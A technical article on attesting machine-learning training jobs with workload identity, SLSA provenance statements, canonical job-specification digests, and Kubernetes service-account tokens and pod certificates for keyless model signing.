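# Workload identity and keyless signing for attesting training jobs

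## What a platform-issued identity for a training job has to prove

A training job runs on a cluster of machines, often for weeks, and produces a model as a set of files. Nobody can tell from those files which code and data produced them. One way to supply this record is workload identity, a name for a running program that its platform vouches for in a short-lived credential. The platform issues the credential while the job runs, the job or the platform uses it to sign the model, and whoever receives the model checks both the signature and the name on it.

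Platform-issued identity comes from automated build and deployment systems, where it replaced passwords and access keys that engineers stored in the job settings. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) describes three problems with those keys. They often persisted in logs or shell history, many pipelines shared the same keys, which made it hard to attribute an action to a job, and replacing a key took manual work across several teams. A short-lived credential avoids most of these problems, but how much it proves about a model depends on exactly what the name in the credential refers to.

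### Signatures, certificates and tokens

A digital signature uses a private key and a public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its digest, a short string (256 bits with the common SHA-256 function) that changes when any bit of the file changes, and combines the digest with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can check the result against the file. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but it does not identify that person.

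The name comes from a certificate, a small document that contains a public key, an identity and a validity period. It carries the signature of a certificate authority, a service whose public key the verifier already trusts. The identity that matters here is in the subject alternative name (SAN) field.

A JSON Web Token (JWT) is also a small signed document, but it usually contains only named fields and no key for its holder. Avirneni's example, for a deployment job, names an issuer, the job as its subject and Amazon's credential service as its audience (the service that should accept it). It expires one hour after issue. Anyone who holds such a token can present it, so a stolen token works until it expires.

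An OpenID Connect (OIDC) issuer is a service that signs identity tokens and publishes the keys others use to check them. GitHub runs one for its build jobs, and a Kubernetes cluster can act as one. A service that receives a token needs the issuer's address and a rule about which subjects to accept, but shares no secret with the job. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a certificate authority that takes a token from an OIDC issuer and returns a certificate for the same identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.

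### What a provenance statement adds to a signature

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) walks through the simplest case. The user downloads IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model from the model hub Hugging Face, runs one command and logs in through a browser. The tool lists every file with its digest and signs the list. Verification succeeds at first and fails after the user deletes one configuration file, so the signature does catch changes. But the signer had no part in training Granite. The certificate names the signer's account and the signature ties that account to these exact files, but neither is evidence of how the files were produced.

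A provenance statement, a signed record of how an artifact was produced, is supposed to close that gap. The usual format comes from SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification whose current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025. On SLSA's account, a bare signature over a file conveys a single bit of information, and signer and verifier have to agree beforehand on what the bit means. In a provenance statement the meaning is explicit. For a trained model, the main fields in SLSA's format would hold the following:

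- `subject`: the digests of the model files.
- `externalParameters`: whatever the person who submitted the job could choose, such as the container image and the arguments.
- `resolvedDependencies`: the artifacts that the job fetched, ideally with their digests. Completeness is "best effort" even at the highest level.
- `builder.id`: the platform that ran the job, including the hardware and the people one has to trust for it to have run faithfully.
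- `invocationId`: an identifier for this one run.

SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted. The platform must record them accurately (and, at the highest level, completely), but the verifier must still compare them with the values expected of a good job. The verifier must also decide which signers to accept for each platform. In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build.

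Build provenance was designed with compilers in mind, but its definitions also cover training, since a "build" is any process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts, and an artifact can be any fixed piece of data. The recipient of ordinary software can sometimes rebuild it from source and compare the results bit for bit. Hardly anyone will repeat three weeks of training on hundreds of GPUs to check a signature, and small differences in the order of floating-point operations would probably lead to different weights anyway. The recipient of a model therefore has little to rely on besides the provenance statement.

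Several parties might rely on a training job's identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the project's model-signing tool, describes a scenario in which model hubs check signatures on upload and show the result on the model's page, while users either repeat the check or trust the hub. A public log of signatures also lets a company notice when an insider releases a model under the company's name. Red Hat anticipates clusters that refuse to deploy a model until it has passed the signature check. The tool itself gives these parties a signature with an identity, which may be a developer's or a workload's. Sigstore described trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step.

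### Kubernetes, as far as it matters here

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on a cluster. It runs them in pods. A pod is one or more containers (programs packaged with their files) that run together on one machine, called a node. A namespace is a named partition of the cluster, typically one per team or project. A pod identifies itself with the credentials of a service account, which Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes as a "non-human account".

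Every request to create or change something goes to the API server. A scheduler assigns each new pod to a node, where an agent called the kubelet starts the containers and keeps them running. For a large job, people usually submit a single job object with a template and a count, and a controller, a program in the control plane, creates the pods from it. As a result, the API server receives the request to create each pod from the controller, and only the request to create the job object from the researcher.

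An example pretraining job has 64 pods with 8 GPUs each, 512 GPUs in all, and runs for 21 days. Every two hours it writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume, for a total of 252 checkpoints. The pods run in the namespace "pretrain" under the service account "trainer". Three researchers may create pods in that namespace.

According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a pod can run as any service account in its namespace, so permission to create pods, or job objects that create them, also grants the access of every account there, along with any stored secrets and disk volumes that a pod can mount. Each of the three researchers can therefore start a pod as "trainer" and, if the checkpoints are on such a volume, attach it. Kubernetes advises administrators to put different levels of trust in different namespaces and to consider boundaries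 inside a namespace "weak". This advice is sound but doesn't help much here, because the three researchers work on the same model and by that rule belong in the same namespace.

### The platform and the tenant

SLSA mainly distinguishes between the people who submit jobs and the machinery that runs them. A tenant, "an untrusted user that builds an artifact on the platform", chooses the external parameters and controls everything that happens inside the job. The control plane interprets those parameters, sets up the environment, starts the run and, from level 2 upward, produces the provenance statement. Administrators run the control plane, and tenants must not be able to alter it.

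In the example, the researchers are the tenants. The API server, the scheduler and the controllers belong to the control plane. The 64 pods form one build environment, because SLSA counts all the machines and containers of a distributed build as one. The tenants control whatever runs inside the pods. The kubelet runs on the same machines as the pods but is part of the platform. Calling the researchers "untrusted" means that the record should still be correct if one of them is careless or somebody steals a login.

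The levels in SLSA's *Build* track measure how well a platform holds that line:

| Level | What the platform does | What it takes to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Generates a provenance statement automatically, perhaps unsigned | Trivial; the level only catches mistakes |
| L2 | Runs the job on hosted infrastructure, and generates and signs the statement itself | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
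| L3 | Also isolates runs from one another, even within one project, and keeps the signing secrets away from the tenant's steps | A vulnerability beyond most adversaries |

For a company worried about its own staff, L2 is mostly a deterrent, because an employee who fakes a record has to do so on purpose and risks being fired. L3 is the first level that requires a trusted control plane to generate or verify every field, with a few exceptions.

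The most surprising exception is the output digest, which SLSA lets the tenant's own steps report, even at L3. In Tekton, a build system on Kubernetes, a companion called Chains waits until a run has finished, takes a snapshot of it, then writes, signs and uploads the provenance statement. The output digest in that statement comes from a text value that the run itself wrote. The example step in Tekton's *SLSA Provenance* documentation builds nothing and prints a fixed digest. The exception does limited harm, because even if the platform computed the digest, a tenant could copy a ready-made file from input to output, and the platform would correctly record it as an output of that run. The rest of the record protects the verifier, because if it accurately shows which program ran, inspecting that program will reveal whether it merely copies files or prints digests.

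Another L3 rule is hard to reconcile with how people train large models. The platform may not open a service that lets someone influence a running build unless the provenance statement records each such interaction among the external parameters. Compilers finish in minutes and nobody needs to intervene, but during a 21-day training run a researcher may well open a shell in a pod or lower the learning rate after the loss jumps. L3 would require the provenance statement to record every such step.

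### Four things an identity can name

An identity for a training job can refer to the machine, the account, the individual run or the job specification (the submitted description of the job, including its image, command, arguments, configuration and data references). These are listed from weakest to strongest by how much a verifier can conclude about the code.

| The identity names | In the example | What else has the same identity |
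|---|---|---|
| The node | One of the machines with GPUs | Every other pod on that machine |
| The namespace and service account | "pretrain" and "trainer" | Every pod that any of the three researchers starts under that account |
| The single pod or job run | A unique ID from the API server | Nothing |
| The job specification | A digest of the specification | Every run of the same specification |

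A verifier can learn from a node identity where the signing program ran, but not whose program it was. The location rules out a laptop and may tie the work to a particular data centre.

A verifier who sees the namespace "pretrain" and the service account "trainer" can conclude that somebody with permission to create pods in that namespace started the program, either directly or through a controller. People often use SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, to express the same kind of name. Avirneni gives the example `spiffe://platform.example.org/ci/team-a/release-runner`, which contains the platform, the team and the role, and stays the same across restarts and new deployments. Access control needs this stability, because a storage service that admits "trainer" today should still admit it tomorrow, after the team has fixed a bug in the code. The stability is a drawback for provenance,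 because a verifier wants to know about such changes and the name doesn't reflect them.

An identifier for the single run lets the verifier tell that run from others and look up what it was. SLSA describes its `invocationId` as a handle for finding logs. The lookup works only if somebody has kept the record and lets the verifier read it, and an outside user of the model usually has no access. If the identifier belongs to the pod rather than the job, the verifier also needs a record that connects the job's pod IDs. There may be well over 64 of them, because some machines will fail over three weeks and the controller will replace their pods.

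With a digest of the job specification, the verifier can skip the lookup. Someone who has reviewed a specification can compute its digest and compare the two without access to the cluster. They still have to know which digest to expect, and if it matters which of two identical runs produced the file, they also need the run's identifier. Some platforms already provide part of this information. The GitHub token that Avirneni prints contains the repository, the workflow file and a commit hash, from which a verifier can learn a good deal about the code. Kubernetes puts nothing comparable into the tokens it issues to pods by default.

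Suppose that on the ninth day one of the three researchers starts another pod in "pretrain" as "trainer", with a different image, either to test a new data loader or to slip altered weights into the series. The pod mounts the checkpoint volume, writes a file in the usual format, requests an identity and signs the file. The platform issues the identity correctly, since the pod does run in that namespace under that account. A verifier who checks only for "pretrain" and "trainer" will accept this file just like any of the 252 real checkpoints. To tell them apart, the verifier needs the identity, or a signed statement that accompanies it, to include a value that distinguishes this pod from the real training job. A part of the platform must write that value so that the researcher cannot choose it.

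## Fixing the job specification and computing its digest

A digest of the job specification is the obvious candidate for that value. The platform can compute it from the job it has accepted, and the researcher cannot change the digest without changing the job. But computing it takes more care than hashing a file, because the specification changes between the researcher's laptop and the GPUs, and it refers only by name to much of what shapes the model.

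### The submitted, admitted and running specifications

Kubernetes' *Jobs* shows two forms of a small job that computes π to 2,000 places. The file the user submits sets little more than a name, an image, a command, a restart policy and a retry limit. The object the API server stores also has a unique ID, a creation time, a status, a selector that the controller uses to find the job's pods, and a dozen defaults such as `parallelism: 1`.

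Before storing an object, the API server also runs admission control, which can check, change or reject the object. Administrators extend this step with webhooks, services that the API server calls over HTTP. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, mutating webhooks, which can change the object, run first, and validating webhooks, which can only accept or reject it, run after all the changes. The API server may call earlier mutating webhooks again if a later one changes the object, so only a validating webhook is guaranteed to receive the final object. A component that hashes the job during admission should do so in the validating phase, or at least recompute the hash there.

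| Version | What its digest describes | Weakness for provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The file that the researcher wrote | Leaves out defaults and everything that webhooks changed |
| Admitted | The job that the control plane agreed to run | Contains the names of some inputs but not their content |
| Running | The processes on the nodes, with the images that each node actually pulled | No single object holds it, and it differs between pods and over time |

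The admitted specification suits provenance best, because the control plane holds it and it includes what the platform added. A digest of the submitted file is also useful for matching a job to a file that colleagues reviewed in git, and a provenance statement can contain both digests. Nobody can derive the admitted specification from the submitted file alone, because it also depends on the cluster's version and webhooks. A reviewer with access to the cluster can submit the job as a dry run, where the API server runs admission without storing anything, and review the result. Reviewers without access need the platform to publish the full admitted specification next to the digest.

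This is more complicated with sidecars, which are helper containers that the platform adds to pods, often to handle their network traffic. Istio's *Installing the Sidecar* describes a mutating webhook that adds a sidecar as each pod is created, without changing the parent object. The sidecar therefore appears in the admitted pods but not in the admitted Job. That is tolerable if only administrators can configure the injection, because a verifier has to trust them anyway, but the provenance statement should list the sidecar's image separately.

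### Inputs that the specification only names

A specification usually refers to a container image by a name and a tag, such as `train:v3`. People with write access to the image registry can move a tag to a different image. Kubernetes' *Images* explains that an image digest, by contrast, is a hash of the content and always refers to the same image. Each node pulls images separately and, with the usual setting, skips the download if it already has the image. Suppose somebody pushes new code to `v3` on the ninth day of the example run. The 64 running pods keep running the old code. On the twelfth day a machine fails, the controller starts a replacement pod on a fresh node, and that pod downloads the new code and joins the other 63. The specification still contains `train:v3`, so the specification's digest is the same as on the first day.

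The remedy is to refer to the image by digest. Tools on the researcher's side, such as kustomize and Skaffold, can insert the digest, and so can a mutating webhook like the "digester" in Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests*. The timing of this change matters more than which tool makes it. If a webhook rewrites only pods, the replacement pod on day twelve gets whatever image the tag refers to by then, so the webhook has to rewrite the template in the parent object once, at admission.

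A validating rule can then reject any job that still has an image without a digest. Administrators should apply that rule to the whole namespace. A webhook can instead select objects by label, but users can then avoid it by setting the labels themselves, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

An image digest may refer to an image index, which lists builds for different processor types. The digest fixes every build on the list, but an Arm node and an x86 node will run different ones.

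Configuration often sits in a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object that holds settings as text, while passwords and keys go into a similar object called a Secret. The job specification contains only the names of these objects, so anyone who may edit the ConfigMap can change the training settings without editing the job specification. The hashed document should therefore include a digest of each ConfigMap's content, which the control plane reads at admission. Kubernetes can make a ConfigMap immutable, but a user with the right permissions can still delete it and create another under the same name, so the content should be checked again when pods start. Publishing a hash of a Secret is a bad idea, because an attacker could recover a short password by hashing guesses. It is better to record only the Secret's name and to keep settings and code out of Secrets.

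Many teams keep their training code on a shared filesystem, or have the container clone a git repository when it starts, so that they can fix a bug without building a new image. The specification then contains a command such as `python /mnt/shared/train.py`, and the digest is the same whatever that file contains. **A specification digest is evidence of what code the job fetches later only if the specification also pins that code.** A git clone needs a full commit hash instead of a branch name. For a shared filesystem, the simplest solution is to copy the code into the image. Packages that a start-up script installs also need hashes, and the script that checks those hashes belongs in the image because otherwise somebody could change it.

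A digest of the whole job specification covers command-line arguments and environment variables. Some teams hash only the training configuration file, so their digest misses any overrides from these sources. In most training programs, command-line arguments take precedence over the file, so a job whose reviewed configuration sets a learning rate of 0.0003 will use 0.0006 if the command ends in `--lr=0.0006`. Environment variables can have the same effect.

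Datasets are the largest input and usually appear in the job specification as a path, such as `/data/corpus-v4`. Hashing 20 terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about five and a half hours on one machine, or five minutes across 64 machines if the storage can keep up. It is easier to hash the data once, when the team builds the dataset, and write a manifest that lists every file with its digest. The job specification then contains the digest of the manifest, and the data loader checks each file against the manifest as it reads it. The loader is in a pinned image, so a reviewer can confirm that it performs this check. Starting weights for fine-tuning need the same treatment.

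### Why the digest should come from the parent object

The 64 pods share one template but are not identical. In an Indexed Job, the kind that suits distributed training, each pod gets a number from 0 to 63. Kubernetes puts this number in an annotation, a label, the hostname and an environment variable. The training program can derive its rank (its position among the workers) from the number. Training systems add their own variables. For example, Kubeflow (2026), a machine-learning toolkit for Kubernetes, injects a different process ID into each worker that uses the JAX framework. Each pod also has its own name, ID and node.

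Hashing the pods as they are would therefore give 64 digests for one job, and more whenever the controller replaces a pod. Removing the fields that differ before hashing would make the digests match, but the list of such fields is long, and two pods can differ in any of them without affecting the digest.

The Job object has none of these differences. The researcher's own request creates it, so the API server can identify who submitted it. Kubernetes also rejects later changes to the image or command in a Job's template, though someone with the right permissions can still change the image of a running pod.

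A documented procedure lets a Job control pods that were created from a different template. A user can delete a Job, leave its pods running, and create a new Job with a hand-written selector that matches them. Kubernetes requires the setting `manualSelector: true` for this, and an admission rule for training namespaces should reject Jobs that use it.

Larger training setups often use JobSet, an extension that creates and restarts several Jobs together. A JobSet object contains the templates for all of them, so it is the right object to hash when there is one. The rule that replaces tags with digests must then cover JobSets too. By default, the JobSet controller recreates every Job after a failure, and a webhook that handles only Jobs and pods would look up the tags again at each restart. Anyone who starts from the PyTorch example in JobSet's *Concepts* could easily have this problem, because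 its image is tagged `latest`.

Kubeflow adds another layer, the TrainJob, from which it generates a JobSet. The researcher writes the TrainJob, but it is the wrong object to hash because it refers by name to a runtime, a template that supplies much of the job. In the example in *Kubeflow Trainer*, the runtime specifies a tagged PyTorch image, and the TrainJob refers to the runtime only as `torch-distributed`. According to Kubeflow's *API Reference*, a TrainJob without trainer settings takes the runtime's defaults, so it may not contain an image. If somebody edits the runtime, the next identical TrainJob can run different code.

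A TrainJob also collects patches from the user, from webhooks and from Kueue, a job queue. Kubeflow's *Runtime Patches* rules out patches to the training container's image, command or arguments. But a patch can still mount a volume over the code directory, which would have much the same effect as changing the image. Kubeflow also writes the current time into each patch, so hashing the TrainJob would give identical submissions different digests. Hashing the generated JobSet avoids these problems because the JobSet contains the merged result.

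### A canonical form

Two programs can write the same JSON object with the fields in a different order, or with `4.50` in place of `4.5`, and the two texts have different digests. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a single way to write each object. Their document, RFC 8785, is informational and not an Internet standard, but several open-source implementations exist. The main rules are short:

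- Leave out all whitespace between elements.
- Sort the fields of every object by name, at every level, but keep the order of arrays.
- Write numbers as JavaScript does, so that `2e-3` becomes `0.002`.
- Leave the text inside strings unchanged and encode the result in UTF-8.

Preserving array order is right for command-line arguments, because a later flag can override an earlier one. JCS treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵). Two different 64-bit random seeds could therefore produce the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such values as strings.

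A signer who keeps the exact bytes of the submitted file can hash them directly, without canonicalisation. But the API server decodes the file and stores the object in its own format, so anyone who later reads the job back needs a canonical form to compare it with what was submitted.

Sorting and spacing are easier to handle than default values. Rundgren and colleagues expect JCS to avoid the trouble people had with XML signatures, partly because JSON has no default values. But Kubernetes fills in defaults, so some of that trouble returns. After an upgrade, the API server may add a new default field, which changes the digest of a job that nobody edited.

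Hashing every field except those on a fixed list is safer than hashing only a fixed list of known fields. A Kubernetes upgrade may then cause an occasional false alarm, which somebody can investigate. Hashing only known fields would avoid these alarms, but if a new version of Kubernetes introduced another way to run code in a pod, the digest would omit it without warning.

The whole calculation is

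d = SHA-256(JCS({"spec": clean(J), "inputs": I}))

where J is the admitted parent object, "clean" drops the listed fields, and I holds the digests of the ConfigMaps and any other input that J only names. Image tags don't appear in the formula because admission has already replaced them in J.

### A worked example

The following specification describes the example run, without its checkpoint and data volumes and with shortened hashes:

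```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: run-17
  namespace: pretrain
spec:
  completionMode: Indexed
  completions: 64
  parallelism: 64
  template:
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: trainer
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: train
        image: registry.example/train:v3
        command: ["python", "/app/train.py"]
        args: ["--config=/etc/train/base.yaml",
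               "--data-manifest=sha256:7d1e...",
               "--lr=0.0003"]
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
        volumeMounts:
        - name: config
          mountPath: /etc/train
      volumes:
      - name: config
        configMap:
          name: train-config
```

At admission a webhook replaces `train:v3` with the digest of the image that the tag refers to at that moment, and the control plane computes a digest of the content of `train-config`. The cleaning step then treats the stored fields as follows:

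| Field | Who wrote it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Image, command, arguments, volumes | Researcher; the webhook replaced the tag | Keep |
| Namespace, service account, number of pods, GPUs | Researcher | Keep |
| Defaults such as `dnsPolicy` | API server | Keep |
| `imagePullPolicy` | API server, unless the researcher set it | Drop |
| Job name, and the labels that repeat it | Researcher; the platform copied it into the labels | Drop |
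| `uid`, `resourceVersion`, `generation`, creation times, `status` | Control plane | Drop |
| `selector` and the `controller-uid` labels | Control plane | Drop |
| `suspend` | Researcher or job queue | Drop |

Dropping the job's name lets a second run of the same specification have the same digest. The selector and the pod template's labels contain the job's unique ID, so a cleaning step that removed only the top-level metadata and the status would produce a new digest for every run. `imagePullPolicy` defaults to `Always` if the researcher wrote the image with the tag `latest`, and to `IfNotPresent` if they wrote it with a digest. Kubernetes does not update this field when the image reference changes, so two jobs with the same pinned image could differ only in their pull policy, which has no effect on which code runs once the image is pinned.

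The `suspend` field changes when a queue releases a waiting job. A queue may also change the GPU request of a suspended job, so the platform should compute the final digest when the job starts.

In canonical form, the entry for the container begins like this (as a single line, broken here for display):

```
{"args":["--config=/etc/train/base.yaml","--data-manifest=sha256:7d1e...",
"--lr=0.0003"],"command":["python","/app/train.py"],
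"image":"registry.example/train@sha256:a41c...","name":"train",
```

Suppose a researcher submits the job again with `--lr=0.0006`. This changes one character in the canonical text, but the new digest has nothing visibly in common with the old one. A verifier who expected the old digest will reject the model and will need both specifications to find out what changed.

Suppose instead that the researcher leaves the file alone and pushes a new image under the tag `v3`. If the platform had hashed the specification with the tag in it, the specification's digest would not change, although new pods would run different code. With the image digest in the template, the push changes neither the running job's digest nor the code in its replacement pods. If the researcher then submits the same file again, the webhook resolves the tag to the new image, and the new job gets a different digest.

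## Getting an identity from Kubernetes itself

Kubernetes gives every pod a service-account token by default, and a job can present this token to a signing service as its identity without any extra software in the cluster. The token names the namespace, service account, pod and node, but it is not tied to the specification digest, and whoever writes the pod specification can choose or influence most of those names. Since version 1.37, released in August 2026, Kubernetes can also deliver certificates to pods, although it does not yet include a program that signs them. The certificates fix one weakness of the tokens.

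### From the volume to the file

A pod receives its token through a projected volume, a directory that the kubelet fills with files. The default volume holds a token for calling the API server. A job that signs its model should have a second token, meant for the signing service, and the researcher can request it in the pod template of `run-17`:

```yaml
volumes:
- name: signing-token
  projected:
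    sources:
    - serviceAccountToken:
        audience: sigstore
        expirationSeconds: 600
        path: token
```

This volume is part of the template, so the specification digest covers it. The token then reaches the container as follows:

1. The Job controller creates a pod. The API server checks that the account "trainer" exists and adds the default token volume, unless the pod or the account opts out. Nobody can change a pod's service account after this point.
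2. The scheduler assigns the pod to a node. The kubelet there sends the API server a TokenRequest with the audience, the lifetime and the pod's name and UID (its unique ID). In Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for these tokens, the request goes to a `/token` address under the service account.
3. The API server checks that the kubelet is asking on behalf of a pod on its own node. It then fills in the fields of the token, which are called claims, and signs them with a private key that tenants cannot read.
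4. The kubelet writes the token to a file in the pod. If all the containers run as the same user, only that user can read the file.
5. The kubelet replaces the file when the token has used up 80% of its lifetime, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

The default token has a nominal lifetime of one hour, and the kubelet replaces it about every 48 minutes, or several hundred times in a 21-day run. The training program must reread the file each time it needs a token. Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes* warns that a container that mounts the volume through a `subPath` (one file or folder inside it) never receives the new files. A short test is unlikely to catch this mistake, because the first token works until it expires.

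### What the token contains

Decoded, a token for one of the 64 pods would look like this, with the IDs shortened:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://oidc.cluster.example",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer",
  "aud": ["sigstore"],
  "iat": 1790812800,
  "nbf": 1790812800,
  "exp": 1790813400,
  "jti": "b27d...",
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "pretrain",
    "serviceaccount": {"name": "trainer", "uid": "c90e..."},
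    "pod": {"name": "run-17-0-x7k2p", "uid": "38fa..."},
    "node": {"name": "gpu-012", "uid": "e615..."}
  }
}
```

The layout follows a sample in Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*. The same page says the project has not documented the schema of the claims under `kubernetes.io` and refers readers to the source code.

| Claim | Meaning | Could the researcher have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|
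| `iss` | Issuer, from the API server's configuration | No |
| `sub` | Subject: the namespace and service account | Yes, among the accounts in any namespace where they may create pods |
| `aud` | Audience: the service that should accept the token | Yes, any text |
| `iat`, `nbf`, `exp` | Times of issue, start and expiry | Only the lifetime, from 10 minutes up to the administrator's limit |
| `jti` | Random ID of this token | No |
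| Service account `uid` | ID that the API server gave the account | No |
| Pod `name` | Name of the pod | Yes, if they create the pod directly |
| Pod `uid` | ID that the API server gave the pod | No |
| Node `name` and `uid` | Machine that runs the pod | Partly, because a pod can ask for a particular node |

An outside service uses the issuer's address to find the public keys, but the issuer in one of Kubernetes' samples is `https://kubernetes.default.svc`, which works only inside a cluster. Google Cloud points out that, with an older form of these tokens, two unrelated clusters can produce the same issuer and subject if they have a namespace and an account with the same names. This can also happen with current tokens if both clusters keep the same internal issuer address. Administrators should give each cluster its own public issuer address. If the API server is not on the internet, they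 can publish the keys elsewhere, as Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains.

The token contains nothing about the image, command, arguments or environment, and it does not name the Job that owns the pod. The pod's name is not reliable evidence of the Job, because a researcher can create a pod by hand and call it `run-17-0-q9w4t`, which matches the Job controller's format of job name, worker number and random suffix. The pod and its specification should be looked up by the UID claim, because nobody can choose a UID.

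### Who else can obtain one

Any pod in the "pretrain" namespace that uses the "trainer" service account gets a token with this subject. The pod that a researcher starts on the ninth day with a different image gets a token that differs from the one above only in the times, the IDs, the pod's name and perhaps the node.

A person can get a token without starting a pod at all. Anyone with permission to create tokens for the account can run this on a laptop, using Kubernetes' command-line tool:

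```
kubectl create token trainer --audience=sigstore \
  --bound-object-kind=Pod --bound-object-name=run-17-0-x7k2p
```

The resulting token contains the name and UID of a real training pod. Its claims are all accurate, since the pod exists and runs under the account named in the token, but a person at a laptop holds the token. A pod's UID in a token is therefore evidence that the pod existed when the token was issued, but not that the token was ever inside the pod.

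An administrator can look up a token's ID in the cluster's audit log to find out whether a kubelet or a person requested the token. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, the proposal that added the `jti` and node claims, has the API server log each token's ID in the entry for the request that created it. The proposal deliberately left the requester out of the token, so a verifier outside the company can't tell who requested it.

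According to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, permission to write Secrets is also enough to obtain a token for the account. This token is an older kind that never expires and has no audience, so a signing service that requires both an expiry time and its own name as the audience will reject it.

Finally, the researchers' code in the container can send the token anywhere, and a researcher who opens a shell in the pod can copy the token file. Denying researchers permission to create tokens does not prevent this.

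The problem is bigger if researchers may run privileged pods, which have extensive access to the underlying machine. Kubernetes warns that users can use such a pod to gain access to the node, where the kubelet keeps its credentials. Two restrictions limit the damage. The API server lets a kubelet request tokens only for pods on its own node, and an admission plugin called NodeRestriction requires each of those tokens to name a pod. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* describes a similar limit on reading, which lets a kubelet read only its own node object and the pods on that node. An attacker who takes over one of the GPU machines can therefore impersonate the pods on that machine but not those on the other 63.

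### A digest in the audience field

The audience is the only claim in the token that can hold arbitrary text from the pod's author, so it may seem a convenient place for the specification digest. A researcher could write `audience: "sha256:9c1f..."` in the volume, and the API server would sign a token with that value. But the API server does not compare the value with anything. A pod with a different image can request the same audience, and the resulting token will look just as official. **A digest in the audience field is the tenant's own claim, even though the platform signed it.**

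A webhook could overwrite the audience with a digest that the platform computed. That would deal with tokens that reach pods through a volume, but anyone allowed to run `kubectl create token` could still request any audience. The audience is also part of the template that the digest covers, so the cleaning step would have to remove the audience before hashing.

Putting a digest in the audience field also defeats the field's purpose. KEP-1205 makes each recipient responsible for rejecting tokens that do not list it as an audience. A signing service that accepted any digest as an audience could not apply this rule. A direct TokenRequest can list several audiences, so one token could contain both the service's name and a digest, but the requester would have supplied both.

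### What binding prevents

The older tokens that KEP-1205 replaced were valid for as long as the service account existed, and anyone who received one could use it anywhere. Tokens in the current design expire, and each is bound to an audience and, for tokens in pods, to the pod object.

Whether a token stops working after its pod is deleted depends on how the recipient checks it. A service can send the token to the API server for a TokenReview, which fails within about a minute of the pod's deletion. Or it can check the signature and dates using the published keys, but then it will accept the token until it expires, even if the pod is gone. An outside certificate authority such as Sigstore's normally has to rely on the published keys.

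If an outside service accepts default Kubernetes tokens and checks only their signatures and dates, somebody who steals one can use it for up to a year. The default token in Kubernetes' sample expires exactly 365 days after issue, although the kubelet requested just over an hour. KEP-1205 introduced this extension because many programs read their token once at start-up and would have failed an hour later. The API server stores the requested expiry in a claim called `warnafter` so that administrators can find these programs. Administrators can also switch the extension off.

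The extension applies only to requests for one particular lifetime (3,607 seconds in Kubernetes' sample), so the signing token above still expires after ten minutes. Ten minutes is the shortest lifetime Kubernetes allows, and it is sensible for signing because Kubernetes cannot revoke an individual token. The only remedy is to delete the pod, which in the example would interrupt a run on 512 GPUs. Even then, services that check tokens themselves would still accept the token until it expired.

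Even a correctly bound token is a bearer token. To use it, the job must send the whole token to the recipient, which can then present it as if it were the job. The audience limits this to services that accept the same audience, and the expiry limits it to ten minutes. KEP-4193 adds a partial defence with the node claim. A service that knows from another source which machine is calling can reject a token that names a different one. But the API server does not check the node claim when somebody presents a pod's token, and a signing service on the internet will rarely know which GPU machine is calling.

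### Pod certificates

A certificate avoids the problem with recipients because its holder sends only the certificate and a signature, and keeps the private key. The Kubernetes project gives this as the reason for pod certificates in its announcement of version 1.37.

The pod specification again contains a projected volume, this time one that names a signer. When the pod is about to start, the kubelet generates a private key and creates a PodCertificateRequest, an object in the Kubernetes API. The signer is a separate controller that watches for requests addressed to it. If it issues a certificate, the kubelet writes the key and the certificate to a file in the pod, and later repeats the process to renew them. If it denies the request, the pod does not start, so a signer can stop a job it does not recognise before the job uses any GPU time.

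*KEP-4317* (2023), the Kubernetes design document, specifies that each request to the signer contains the namespace and the names and UIDs of the pod, the service account and the node. The NodeRestriction plugin checks that these match a real pod, that the pod is pending or running on the named node, and that the request comes from that node's kubelet. The signer can therefore trust these fields without checking them again. The document also says that a privileged user or program can create requests on behalf of other workloads, so administrators should reserve that permission for kubelets.

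Four values come from the pod's author:

| In the pod specification | What reaches the signer | What Kubernetes checks |
|---|---|---|
| `signerName` | The same name | Only a controller with permission to sign under that name can issue |
| `keyType` | A public key of that type | That the type is on a short list and that the kubelet holds the private key |
| `maxExpirationSeconds` | The same number, as an upper limit | That it is between 1 hour and 91 days |
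| `userAnnotations` | The same text, as `unverifiedUserAnnotations` | Basic format and total size |

A specification digest placed in `userAnnotations` would reach the signer unchanged. As with the audience, the researcher would have written it, but here the field's name at least identifies it as user-supplied. Kubernetes' *Certificates and Certificate Signing Requests* says signers should not trust these values without verifying them and should deny requests with annotation keys they do not recognise. It also allows a signer to load the pod and consult other information, so a custom signer could add a digest that the platform computed.

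KEP-4317 is inconsistent about whether a pod's author can request DNS names and IP addresses for the pod's certificate. In one passage, the author requests them and the kubelet puts them into the certificate signing request. Elsewhere, the API server verifies that this request is empty apart from the public key, and the volume has no field for such names. Kubernetes' documentation matches the stricter version.

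A certificate's maximum lifetime is 24 hours unless the pod's author sets a different one. Kubernetes has no built-in signers yet. Any it adds will be limited to 24 hours, while other signers may issue certificates for up to 91 days. The announcement's author expects at least two built-in signers, one for server certificates and one for SPIFFE client certificates, and offers a sample project called Tinycert in the meantime. Tinycert's SPIFFE signer puts the namespace and service account into the certificate, the same information as in a token's subject.

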